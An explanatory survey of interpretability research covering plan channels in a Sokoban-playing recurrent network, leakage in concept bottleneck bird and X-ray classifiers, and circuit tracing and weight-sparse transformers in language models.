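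| Channels without memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, because they involve the same number of channels. Most of the network's useful memory is evidently in the path channels.

The test behind the 10.5% figure leaves the other channels' immediate calculations intact, so it does not show that those channels hardly matter. In their notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues report that ablating one of them, which mainly detects targets and boxes, changed what happened on 18 of 20 levels. The next-action channels also belong to this group, and the agent could hardly move sensibly without them.

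### Direct reading compared with probes

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels to try to make the agent take a different move from the one the network had chosen. They counted a success if they could produce any of the alternative moves, and compared the results with those from the probes in their 2024 paper.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the grid | 99.7% |
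| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| 2024 probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| 2024 probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two scores near 100% are the least informative about planning, because those channels hold a move the network has already chosen. The agent-movement channels score only 53.2%, probably because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels have no effect then.

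The table also uses the most generous probe scores available. The 82.5% from the 2024 paper is the share of cases in which at least one of three alternative directions worked. Averaged over the attempted directions, the box probe succeeded 49.3% of the time and the agent probe 7.1%. The channels were scored by the same generous rule, so the scores are comparable in that respect, but the 2024 tests used especially hard levels.

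For boxes, direct reading is therefore only slightly better than a probe, and the 3.8-point gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two scores. The gap is much wider for the agent's movements. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Suppose channel A controls the agent, channel B only tends to rise with it, and a probe gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The smallest change that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.29 to A and 1.18 to B. This weakens the intervention, because most of the change goes into a channel that doesn't affect the agent. The probe could still predict the agent's moves very well, because prediction only requires the two channels to rise and fall together.

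Probes may also have misled the researchers about whether the network searches. In 2024, they concluded with low confidence that it did not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best, partly because they could not find a probe for the value of each plan. The 2025 paper argues that the path channels did encode this value, as the strength of the plan itself. The slides more cautiously call the strength "sort of a value function", which seems right, because it does not measure how much reward a route would bring. When the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, it settled on the one with 13 steps over the one with 7. It normally settles on short routes only because they join up sooner.

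Finding a plan with probes also seems easier to automate than explaining how the network makes it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but not their answers. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did best on the findings from probing, had more trouble with interventions, and missed that the network plans from both ends. Newer models have since replaced the ones the agents ran on, so the result is better evidence of which part of the work is harder than of what AI can do now.

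### Stretching the plan to a 40 × 40 level

FAR.AI's network trained only on 10 × 10 levels, and its final module accepts only that size. The 2024 researchers replaced that module with a simple probe that reads the next move from the last layer, so that they could run the convolutional part on larger grids. The modified network solved some much larger levels but failed on others that people would find easy, such as a long zigzag corridor on a grid of 16 × 16 or more.

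The path channels show why, as their activations fade when a path gets longer, and on large levels the plan dies out after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the recurrent kernels by a constant. These kernels update the layers' activations from pass to pass, and they include the extension kernels and all others between the layers' channels. The network then solved zigzags up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end.

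The paper is inconsistent about the constant. Its main text gives 1.4 for the 40 × 40 level, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan going in a loop at 1.4. An example with invented numbers illustrates why the appendix is easier to believe. If each extension keeps 85% of the activation, only about 9% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, so the signal survives almost unchanged. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119%, so after 15 squares the signal would be nearly 14 times as strong if nothing limited it, and a wrong path would be very hard to erase.

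The repair is a better test of understanding than most because Taufeeque and colleagues saw the fault in the activations and then fixed it by changing weights. The edit was still imprecise. If fading path channels were the whole problem, strengthening only those channels' kernels should have been enough, but the researchers report that this did not work as well.

### Four more networks

An explanation of one trained network might depend on chance details of its training, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks that started from different random weights. A program labelled channels whose activations predicted future moves accurately enough, and found between 28 and 36 movement and next-action channels in each network. All four networks had short-term and long-term channels, and their averaged kernels extended paths forwards and backwards. Most of the networks also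 showed the competition between directions.

The program was less thorough than the manual work. On the original network, its labels for movement channels matched the human ones only moderately well, scoring 73.7% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly labelled channels. The researchers did not repeat all the interventions on the other networks, but it would be a strange coincidence if the same kernels appeared in all of them without doing the same job.

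### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap in the explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them in one table as not very useful, but write in the main text that they are sometimes important and seem to play a part on harder levels. They call these channels heuristics, which names an unknown influence on the plan without explaining it. The 29 combined channels also lack the simple meaning of a single direction. They resemble the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1, though the things they mix are related.

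Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. It may push one box part of the way, move another and return to the first, which saves steps, but nobody knows what determines when it switches. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares instead of spreading in every direction. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Someone who knew everything in the paper would still make wrong predictions in such cases.

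### Why this network was readable

Sokoban made the network much easier to interpret because every plan consists of pushes in four directions from identifiable squares. The researchers therefore knew what to look for and could check a label against what the agent did later. They would have no such list of possible meanings for a channel halfway through an image classifier.

Each channel has one value per square of the game grid, so the plan has the same layout as the game. The kernels reach only neighbouring squares, so a long path has to grow in visible stages. The network applies the same kernels at every square and on every pass. It has only three layers of 32 channels, so a few people could inspect every channel, which would be impractical for even a small language model.

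The encoder has no non-linear step, which made the link from pixels to plan exact. This probably mattered less than the layout, since researchers could have found the path channels even with a non-linear encoder. Taufeeque and colleagues studied no other architecture or game in this detail. Looking for the same plan in a transformer trained on Sokoban would help show how much the game and the convolutions each made the plan easier to trace.

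## Bird classifiers trained to name their intermediate results

Taufeeque and colleagues had to work out what the Sokoban network's channels meant after training. Another approach is to choose the concepts first and train a network to compute them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) does this for bird photographs. Its model first predicts a fixed list of attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those attributes alone.

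The photographs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species in which crowdworkers marked the birds' attributes. Koh and colleagues kept 112 yes-or-no attributes. The first stage is Inception-v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with one layer resized to 112 units, one per attribute. The second stage is a weighted sum for each species s:

score(s) = b(s) + Σ w(j, s) · v(j), summed over the 112 attributes

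where v(j) is the predicted value of attribute j, and training sets the weights w and the constants b.

By design, the photograph can affect the predicted species only through these 112 numbers. Anyone can print them, multiply them by the weights and see exactly how much each one added to a score. This last step would satisfy Lipton's decomposability if each number measured the feature it is named after. The first stage is still an ordinary deep network, and the design does not show how it gets from pixels to "yellow belly".

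### Three ways to train the two stages

In independent training, the first stage learns to predict attributes from photographs, and the second learns to predict species from the true attributes. Sequential training differs only in that the second stage learns from the first stage's predictions, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

species loss + λ · (sum of the attribute losses)

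where each loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and λ sets how much the attributes matter. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for birds.

| Training | Species error | Average attribute error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no attributes | 17.5% | – |

Joint training therefore closes most of the gap to an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis from ten clinical signs such as bone spurs, all three versions did at least as well as an ordinary network.

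Training for attributes also makes them easier to read from the network. When Koh and colleagues trained a probe to find the same attributes in the ordinary bird classifier, the probe's error was 9.3%. The bottleneck also made the classifier less dependent on backgrounds. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. The joint model probably did better because many species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds.

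### Correcting an attribute

If the model mistakes a bird's wing colour, a person can correct that value and rerun the second stage. Koh and colleagues simulated this by taking the correct values from the dataset. In some of their examples, correcting one group of related attributes changed a wrong species prediction to the right one. Overall, accuracy rose substantially only after they corrected several randomly chosen groups. Corrections helped the independent model most and did not improve the joint model.

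Correcting the sequential and joint models is difficult partly because their second stage receives raw scores with no upper limit, so no particular score means "certainly yellow". The researchers set a unit to the 95th percentile of its training scores for "present" and to the 5th for "absent". When they passed probabilities to the joint model's second stage instead, corrections worked better, but species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

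The bird experiment also makes correction look easier than it would be in practice. Because individual crowdworkers' annotations were unreliable, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. All photographs of a species therefore have the same attribute list, so supplying the whole list practically identifies the species. The researchers did exclude attributes not visible in a photograph, and they acknowledged that the results were optimistic.

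The X-rays are a better test because radiologists assessed each image separately. Correcting only two of the ten signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale.

### When 0.7 and 0.8 mean different species

Suppose species A and B both have yellow bellies and no other attribute separates them. The first stage usually gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. Both values mean "probably yellow", but a second stage can use the difference. For example, B's score minus A's could be 20v − 15, where v is the probability.

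| Photograph | Value of "yellow belly" | B's score minus A's | Predicted species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.7 | −1 | A |
| Species B | 0.8 | 1 | B |
| Species A, after a person confirms the yellow belly | 1 | 5 | B |

The value carries information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. In the last row, replacing the value with one that is true of the bird changes a correct answer to a wrong one, because the replacement overwrites the information that identified A.

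This arrangement lowers the total loss in joint training. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering A's value from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the average attribute loss by about 0.07, or 0.0007 after weighting by λ = 0.01. Separating the species lowers the species loss from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.31, a drop more than 500 times as large as the weighted increase in attribute loss.

### Leakage in X-rays and handwritten digits

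Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated leakage by training X-ray models with a single clinical sign in the bottleneck. Models given that sign's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the sign. The joint models' errors were only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten signs. The number labelled as a single sign evidently carried much of the information the model needed about the whole knee.

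Independent and sequential models, whose first stage is trained without the final label, performed much more like the model with the true value. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training this way does not solve the problem. They trained a sequential model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using only two attributes, "is a four" and "is a five". They had removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both attributes was always "no". Accuracy should therefore have been 50%, but it was 69%.

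Training did not reward the first stage for encoding whether a digit was odd or even. But its probabilities depend on how closely an image resembles a four or a five, and that resemblance varies between digits. The second stage learned to use those small differences. The same could happen with the two yellow-bellied species if A's yellow were paler.

### Rounding the values

Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.7 and 0.8. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested binary attributes on the same birds. They trained the second stage on true binary values, so it could not learn a threshold such as 0.75. One version also predicted the attributes in sequence, basing each prediction on the earlier ones, so it could learn, for example, that two wing colours rarely occur together.

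| Model | Species correct | All 112 attributes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Binary | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Binary, predicted in sequence | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The second row uses a harsh standard, since one mistake among the 112 attributes counts as failure, but it still shows how little the species prediction may depend on correct attributes. Using binary values lowered species accuracy by about three percentage points, and predicting them in sequence recovered most of the loss. Corrections improved both binary models but quickly made the joint ones worse. The sequential model took about five times as long to train as an ordinary bottleneck.

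The two figures in the last row are suspiciously close. A network that first recognised the species and then looked up its attributes would produce the same pattern, because every photograph of a species has the same attribute list. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that such a network could score 100% on attributes without detecting any of them, and that rounding does not prevent this. They trained a new classifier to predict species from a joint model's attribute values, and it was 69.0% accurate with the original values and 68.5% accurate after rounding.

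The audit also used the crowdworkers' original annotations, which differ between photographs of the same species. The best of three classifiers given only these annotations identified 37.5% of the birds, while a classifier given the rounded predictions of a joint model trained on the same kind of annotation identified 52.1%. The predicted attributes were more informative about the species than the real annotations. Some of this extra information may be legitimate, since a network can smooth out crowdworkers' mistakes, but binary values do not guarantee that a bottleneck is free of leakage.

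### Restricting each unit, or adding unnamed ones

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the problem to the training objective, which rewards a unit for predicting its attribute but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. In principle, one unit could encode the entire photograph. The paper adds a penalty based on the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the attribute is present and −3 if it is absent. For both species A and species B, this penalty would pull the "yellow belly" unit towards 3.

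This makes corrections well defined, because 3 is now the value that means "present". But if A and B share every listed attribute, a model without leakage can't tell them apart. The penalty also doesn't stop a network from inferring a hidden leg's colour from the species, because the inferred value still matches the label.

Extra unnamed channels can hold information that the named ones leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues hoped that adding such a channel would keep each named channel free of information about other attributes. They tested this on artificial data with three independent attributes, one of them unlabelled. The unnamed channel did not reliably learn the unlabelled attribute, and the named channels still carried information about one another.

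Havasi and colleagues had more success by making both the named and unnamed channels binary. With up to 100 unnamed channels, their models matched the accuracy of joint models trained on the same incomplete lists, and corrections still worked. A user can also average out the unnamed channels to get a prediction based only on the named ones, but loses the accuracy that the unnamed channels added.

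Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is desirable because real attribute lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird attributes, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed channels identified 73.3% and predicted the named attributes almost as well. Correcting its named attributes still helped because training also penalised the species errors it made after all the named values had been replaced with the true ones. Without this penalty, corrections did not help.

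Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent models with different random starting weights. This shows that the model with extra channels uses the named attributes in a similar way, but hundreds of small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Since both models predicted the 22 attributes about equally well, the 26-point gain must come mostly from the unnamed channels. These channels may suit a user who mainly wants accuracy and the ability to make corrections, but they make decisions harder to trace because the model again relies on intermediate results without names, which the bottleneck was supposed to prevent.

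### Measuring leakage

Leakage often improves accuracy, so ordinary test scores do not reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes a basketball team's name in the attribute "young" because this helps it predict "male". The paper's leakage score compares how well the learned and true attributes predict the label, and counts only cases where the learned ones do better.

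Other scores use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If species A and B are equally common, the true value of "yellow belly" reveals nothing about which one a photograph shows, while a value that is always 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B reveals one bit. The difference is the leakage, which researchers have to estimate when there are more species and the values are noisy. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their estimates depended on the classifier they used, and they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

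*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports such a score for four designs, from one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each attribute with a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. A design that predicts the label from the image instead of from its attributes scored lowest, at 0.002. Its attributes barely leak, but they also don't explain the prediction, so a low score is reassuring only if the model uses the attributes to predict the label.

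A blunter test is to shuffle the attribute lists among the training photographs and retrain the model. The attributes then contain no information about the image or the label, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this test and a second, which gives the model all the true attributes and checks whether accuracy drops. It reports strong leakage in a "label-free" model, which needs no human attribute annotations, but no sign of leakage in the model it proposes.

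### Wing attributes predicted from the head

Even without leakage between the two stages, the first stage may predict an attribute from the wrong part of the bird. In Margeloiu and colleagues' attribution maps, the prediction of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the eye was often important, and that models could predict bill length without seeing the bill. Attribution maps can mislead, and Margeloiu and colleagues doubted whether existing methods suited these models.

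Saralajew and colleagues avoided attribution by using a network in which each attribute value comes from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could trace the value to its exact patch. When they trained this network on the majority-vote labels, the strongest patch was near the correct part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. With the original annotations, the figures were 59% and 46%. Under majority voting, a network that can recognise the species from the head can predict every attribute, including those of the wings and tail.

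Blurring parts of the photographs supported this explanation. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the values of head attributes by an average of 0.755, while blurring another part lowered the values of that part's attributes by only 0.135. Using small patches also made the attribute values less useful for identifying species. A classifier given only those values was 72% accurate when the network saw the whole bird, but 43% accurate when it saw small patches.

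The researchers repeated the blurring test on a concept embedding model, which displays one probability per attribute but predicts the species from the longer lists of numbers behind them. Blurring the relevant part lowered the displayed probability by only 0.034 on average but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so someone reading the list of attributes would have seen almost no reason for the change.

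## Tracing a two-step answer through a language model

Koh and colleagues could list 112 attributes in advance because people already have a vocabulary for identifying birds. A language model has to continue any text, so nobody could write such a list for it, and researchers have to find its intermediate results after training.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attaches a long list of numbers, called a vector, to each. Every layer adds to these vectors in two ways. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a group of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. These vectors can't usefully be drawn as pictures, unlike a convolutional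 network's activations, which lie on a grid that matches the photograph, and its kernels, which can be drawn as small images. The numbers in the vector for "Dallas", for example, have no spatial layout and are in no particular order.

### Changing a number inside a sum

Arithmetic is a convenient starting point because the intermediate values are known. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports that transformers trained on mathematics encode the result of each operation in the vector attached to its operator, such as a plus sign. In *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers* (2023), Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues also tried to alter such values.

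A six-layer transformer trained on 190,000 problems with up to five additions or subtractions solved new ones almost perfectly. The researchers then joined all the vectors in a layer into one and looked for the ten directions in which the combined vector varied most from problem to problem. For problems of the form a − (b − c), the position along one direction in the third layer had a correlation of 0.973 with b.

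To test whether the network used this direction, they gave it 617 − (555 − 602), which equals 664, and shifted the activations along the direction by different amounts. The network's answers ranged from about 200 to 1,000. An answer y would be correct if b were 1,219 − y, so an answer of 700 would be correct if b were 519 instead of 555.

This method can translate any change in the answer into a change in b, so a changed answer does not show that the direction stores b. Matsumoto and colleagues therefore replaced the 555 in the problem with other numbers and compared the resulting activations with those implied by the intervention, finding a correlation of 0.986. A direction in the fourth layer failed the same test badly, although its correlation with b was 0.81. The network apparently still encoded the number there but used it less.

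The weakness of this example is that b is written in the problem. Altering b − c would be more interesting, because the network has to compute it.

### Building a graph for one prompt

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two papers together that apply the idea to ordinary text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

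Many of the model's neurons are polysemantic, so the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for its MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the MLPs' output from their input. It consists of artificial neurons called "features", only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

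The researchers use it to draw an "attribution graph" for a single prompt:

1. Run the prompt through the original model, record its attention patterns and treat them as fixed.
2. Replace the MLPs with the features, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original output.
3. Draw a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely next token.
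4. Draw an edge from each node to every later node it contributes to.
5. Delete the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
7. Change the corresponding activations in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The value of an edge from feature s to feature t is

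A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the weight between them, including any paths through the fixed attention patterns. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge is worth 2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the step that decides whether it is active. Multiplying by the activation also avoids the trouble with ranking connections by weight alone.

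Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so pruning is important. To measure influence, a program takes the absolute values of the edge weights and rescales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. A made-up graph shows the calculation.

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | "Texas" 0.6, "say a capital" 0.3, error 0.1 |
| "Texas" | the word "Dallas" 0.7, error 0.3 |
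| "Say a capital" | the word "capital" 0.8, error 0.2 |

The influence of a path is the product of its edge weights. The word "Dallas" has an influence of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 on the output, and "capital" has 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Together they account for 0.66, and the other 0.34 comes from error terms, which nobody can trace further. In a real example from Ameisen and colleagues, the traceable share was 0.61. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of a graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

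### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do so in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital". These two groups then activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

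The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model, setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues identified the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland, then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced this answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. So the model has an intermediate result that represents the state, and later layers use it to choose a capital.

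The tests are less reliable for measuring how strong each connection is. Negative values may put the model in a state that no text would produce. The researchers generally tried the intervention over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between graph and model is also automatic, because the method holds the MLP outputs fixed in the layers where it intervenes. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat the change in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

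The same method revealed an intermediate result that the model computes well before using it. When Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing these features at the line break changed the last word of the second line, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

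### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku appears to add numbers along several paths rather than keeping a single running total. For 36 + 59, one path computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and the results combine near the end of the network to give 95.

A "6 plus 9" feature may seem an odd intermediate step, but Ameisen and colleagues show why something like it has to exist. Suppose a feature adds up a contribution from each of two numbers, and write F(x, y) for the total. Then

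F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4)

because each side contains the same four contributions. If a feature is to detect sums of 5, both terms on the left have to be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so (with a threshold of zero) the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, which is why the network needs something in between.

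When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph correctly predicts which digit will be wrong, but not always what the new digit will be.

Arithmetic also gave the researchers a rare chance to check their feature labels, because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5 when they relied on ordinary text alone. They expect such mistakes to be more common for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

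### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these examples the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is that the substitute is not very accurate. In an 18-layer test model, the version with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token.

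Adding the error terms makes the substitute's output match the original model's exactly on the prompt in question. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right. On unusual text, error terms can make up almost the entire explanation. One prompt contained a request for malicious software, disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace why the model refused the request.

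A substitute can also produce the right activations through different computations from the original model's. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for one or two steps than for a long chain of steps.

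Each graph also describes just one prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. A feature that looks like a general "say 'during'" feature in one graph may cover only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word. The researchers could instead read the weights between features directly, as Olah's group did in InceptionV1, but millions of features share the same vectors, so many pairs that are never active together still have large weights between them. These weights have no effect on real text.

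### Why the model attends where it does

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out part of the explanation, and sometimes the most important part. In one prompt, a narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally, and the text later stops after another "Aunt", which Haiku follows with "Sally". The original graph accounts for this with an edge from the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model copied that word and not another.

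Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. A transformer's attention consists of many parallel units, called heads. Each head gives every earlier token a score and copies most from the tokens with the highest ones. Apart from constant and error terms, the score is

score = Σ f(i) · g(j) · m(i, j), summed over i and j

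where f(i) is the strength of feature i on the current token, g(j) is the strength of feature j on the earlier token, and m(i, j) depends on the head's weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features attracted the head's attention.

For the second "Aunt", an important term involved a feature on "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the scores of 3–10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War gave a similar result. Some heads attended to a feature that marked 1945 as the correct answer, which explains how the model found the letter B.

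The scores don't fully explain attention, because tokens compete for it. A head may attend to "Sally" because other names have low scores, and the researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Their new graphs also replace the cross-layer transcoder with sparse autoencoders, so contributions through the MLPs are no longer exactly linear and may hold only for the prompt being traced.

### Training with almost every weight set to zero

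In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided substitutes by training models whose weights were mostly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

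The models learned from Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else was replaced with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry values between layers. With simplified values, its two main neurons work like this:

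| Token | "Quote detector" | "Quote type" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quotation mark | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quotation mark | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

An attention head uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A positive value leads to a double quotation mark and a negative one to a single mark. Every step uses the model's own weights. But this task uses only 9 of the 41 connections between the central parts of the circuit and the rest of the network.

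Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. It computes the average number of opening brackets per token and checks whether this reaches a threshold of, say, 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | One |
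| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and the complete model did make it, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure that nobody had noticed is a much harder test than explaining a correct answer. The researchers also got the sparse model to add two brackets to a simple list by putting stray opening brackets in a comment before it.

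Gao and colleagues chose three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and studying each by hand took about a day. Even the account of the bracket task leaves out 59 components with 1,217 connections.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger sparse models offered a better balance between ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models.

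They hope instead to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's activations for quote type and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect.

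### Testing one weight at a time

Finding a small circuit for a chosen task does not show that the rest of a sparse model is intelligible. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled non-zero weights from the MLPs of four small models to find out when each one matters. They set each weight to zero in turn, collected the passages where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those passages, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 299".

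To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.002, which recovers 80% of the loss. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.009, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

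| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on short stories are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training clearly helped, but about nine in ten of the remaining weights still had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, without explaining what it contributes.

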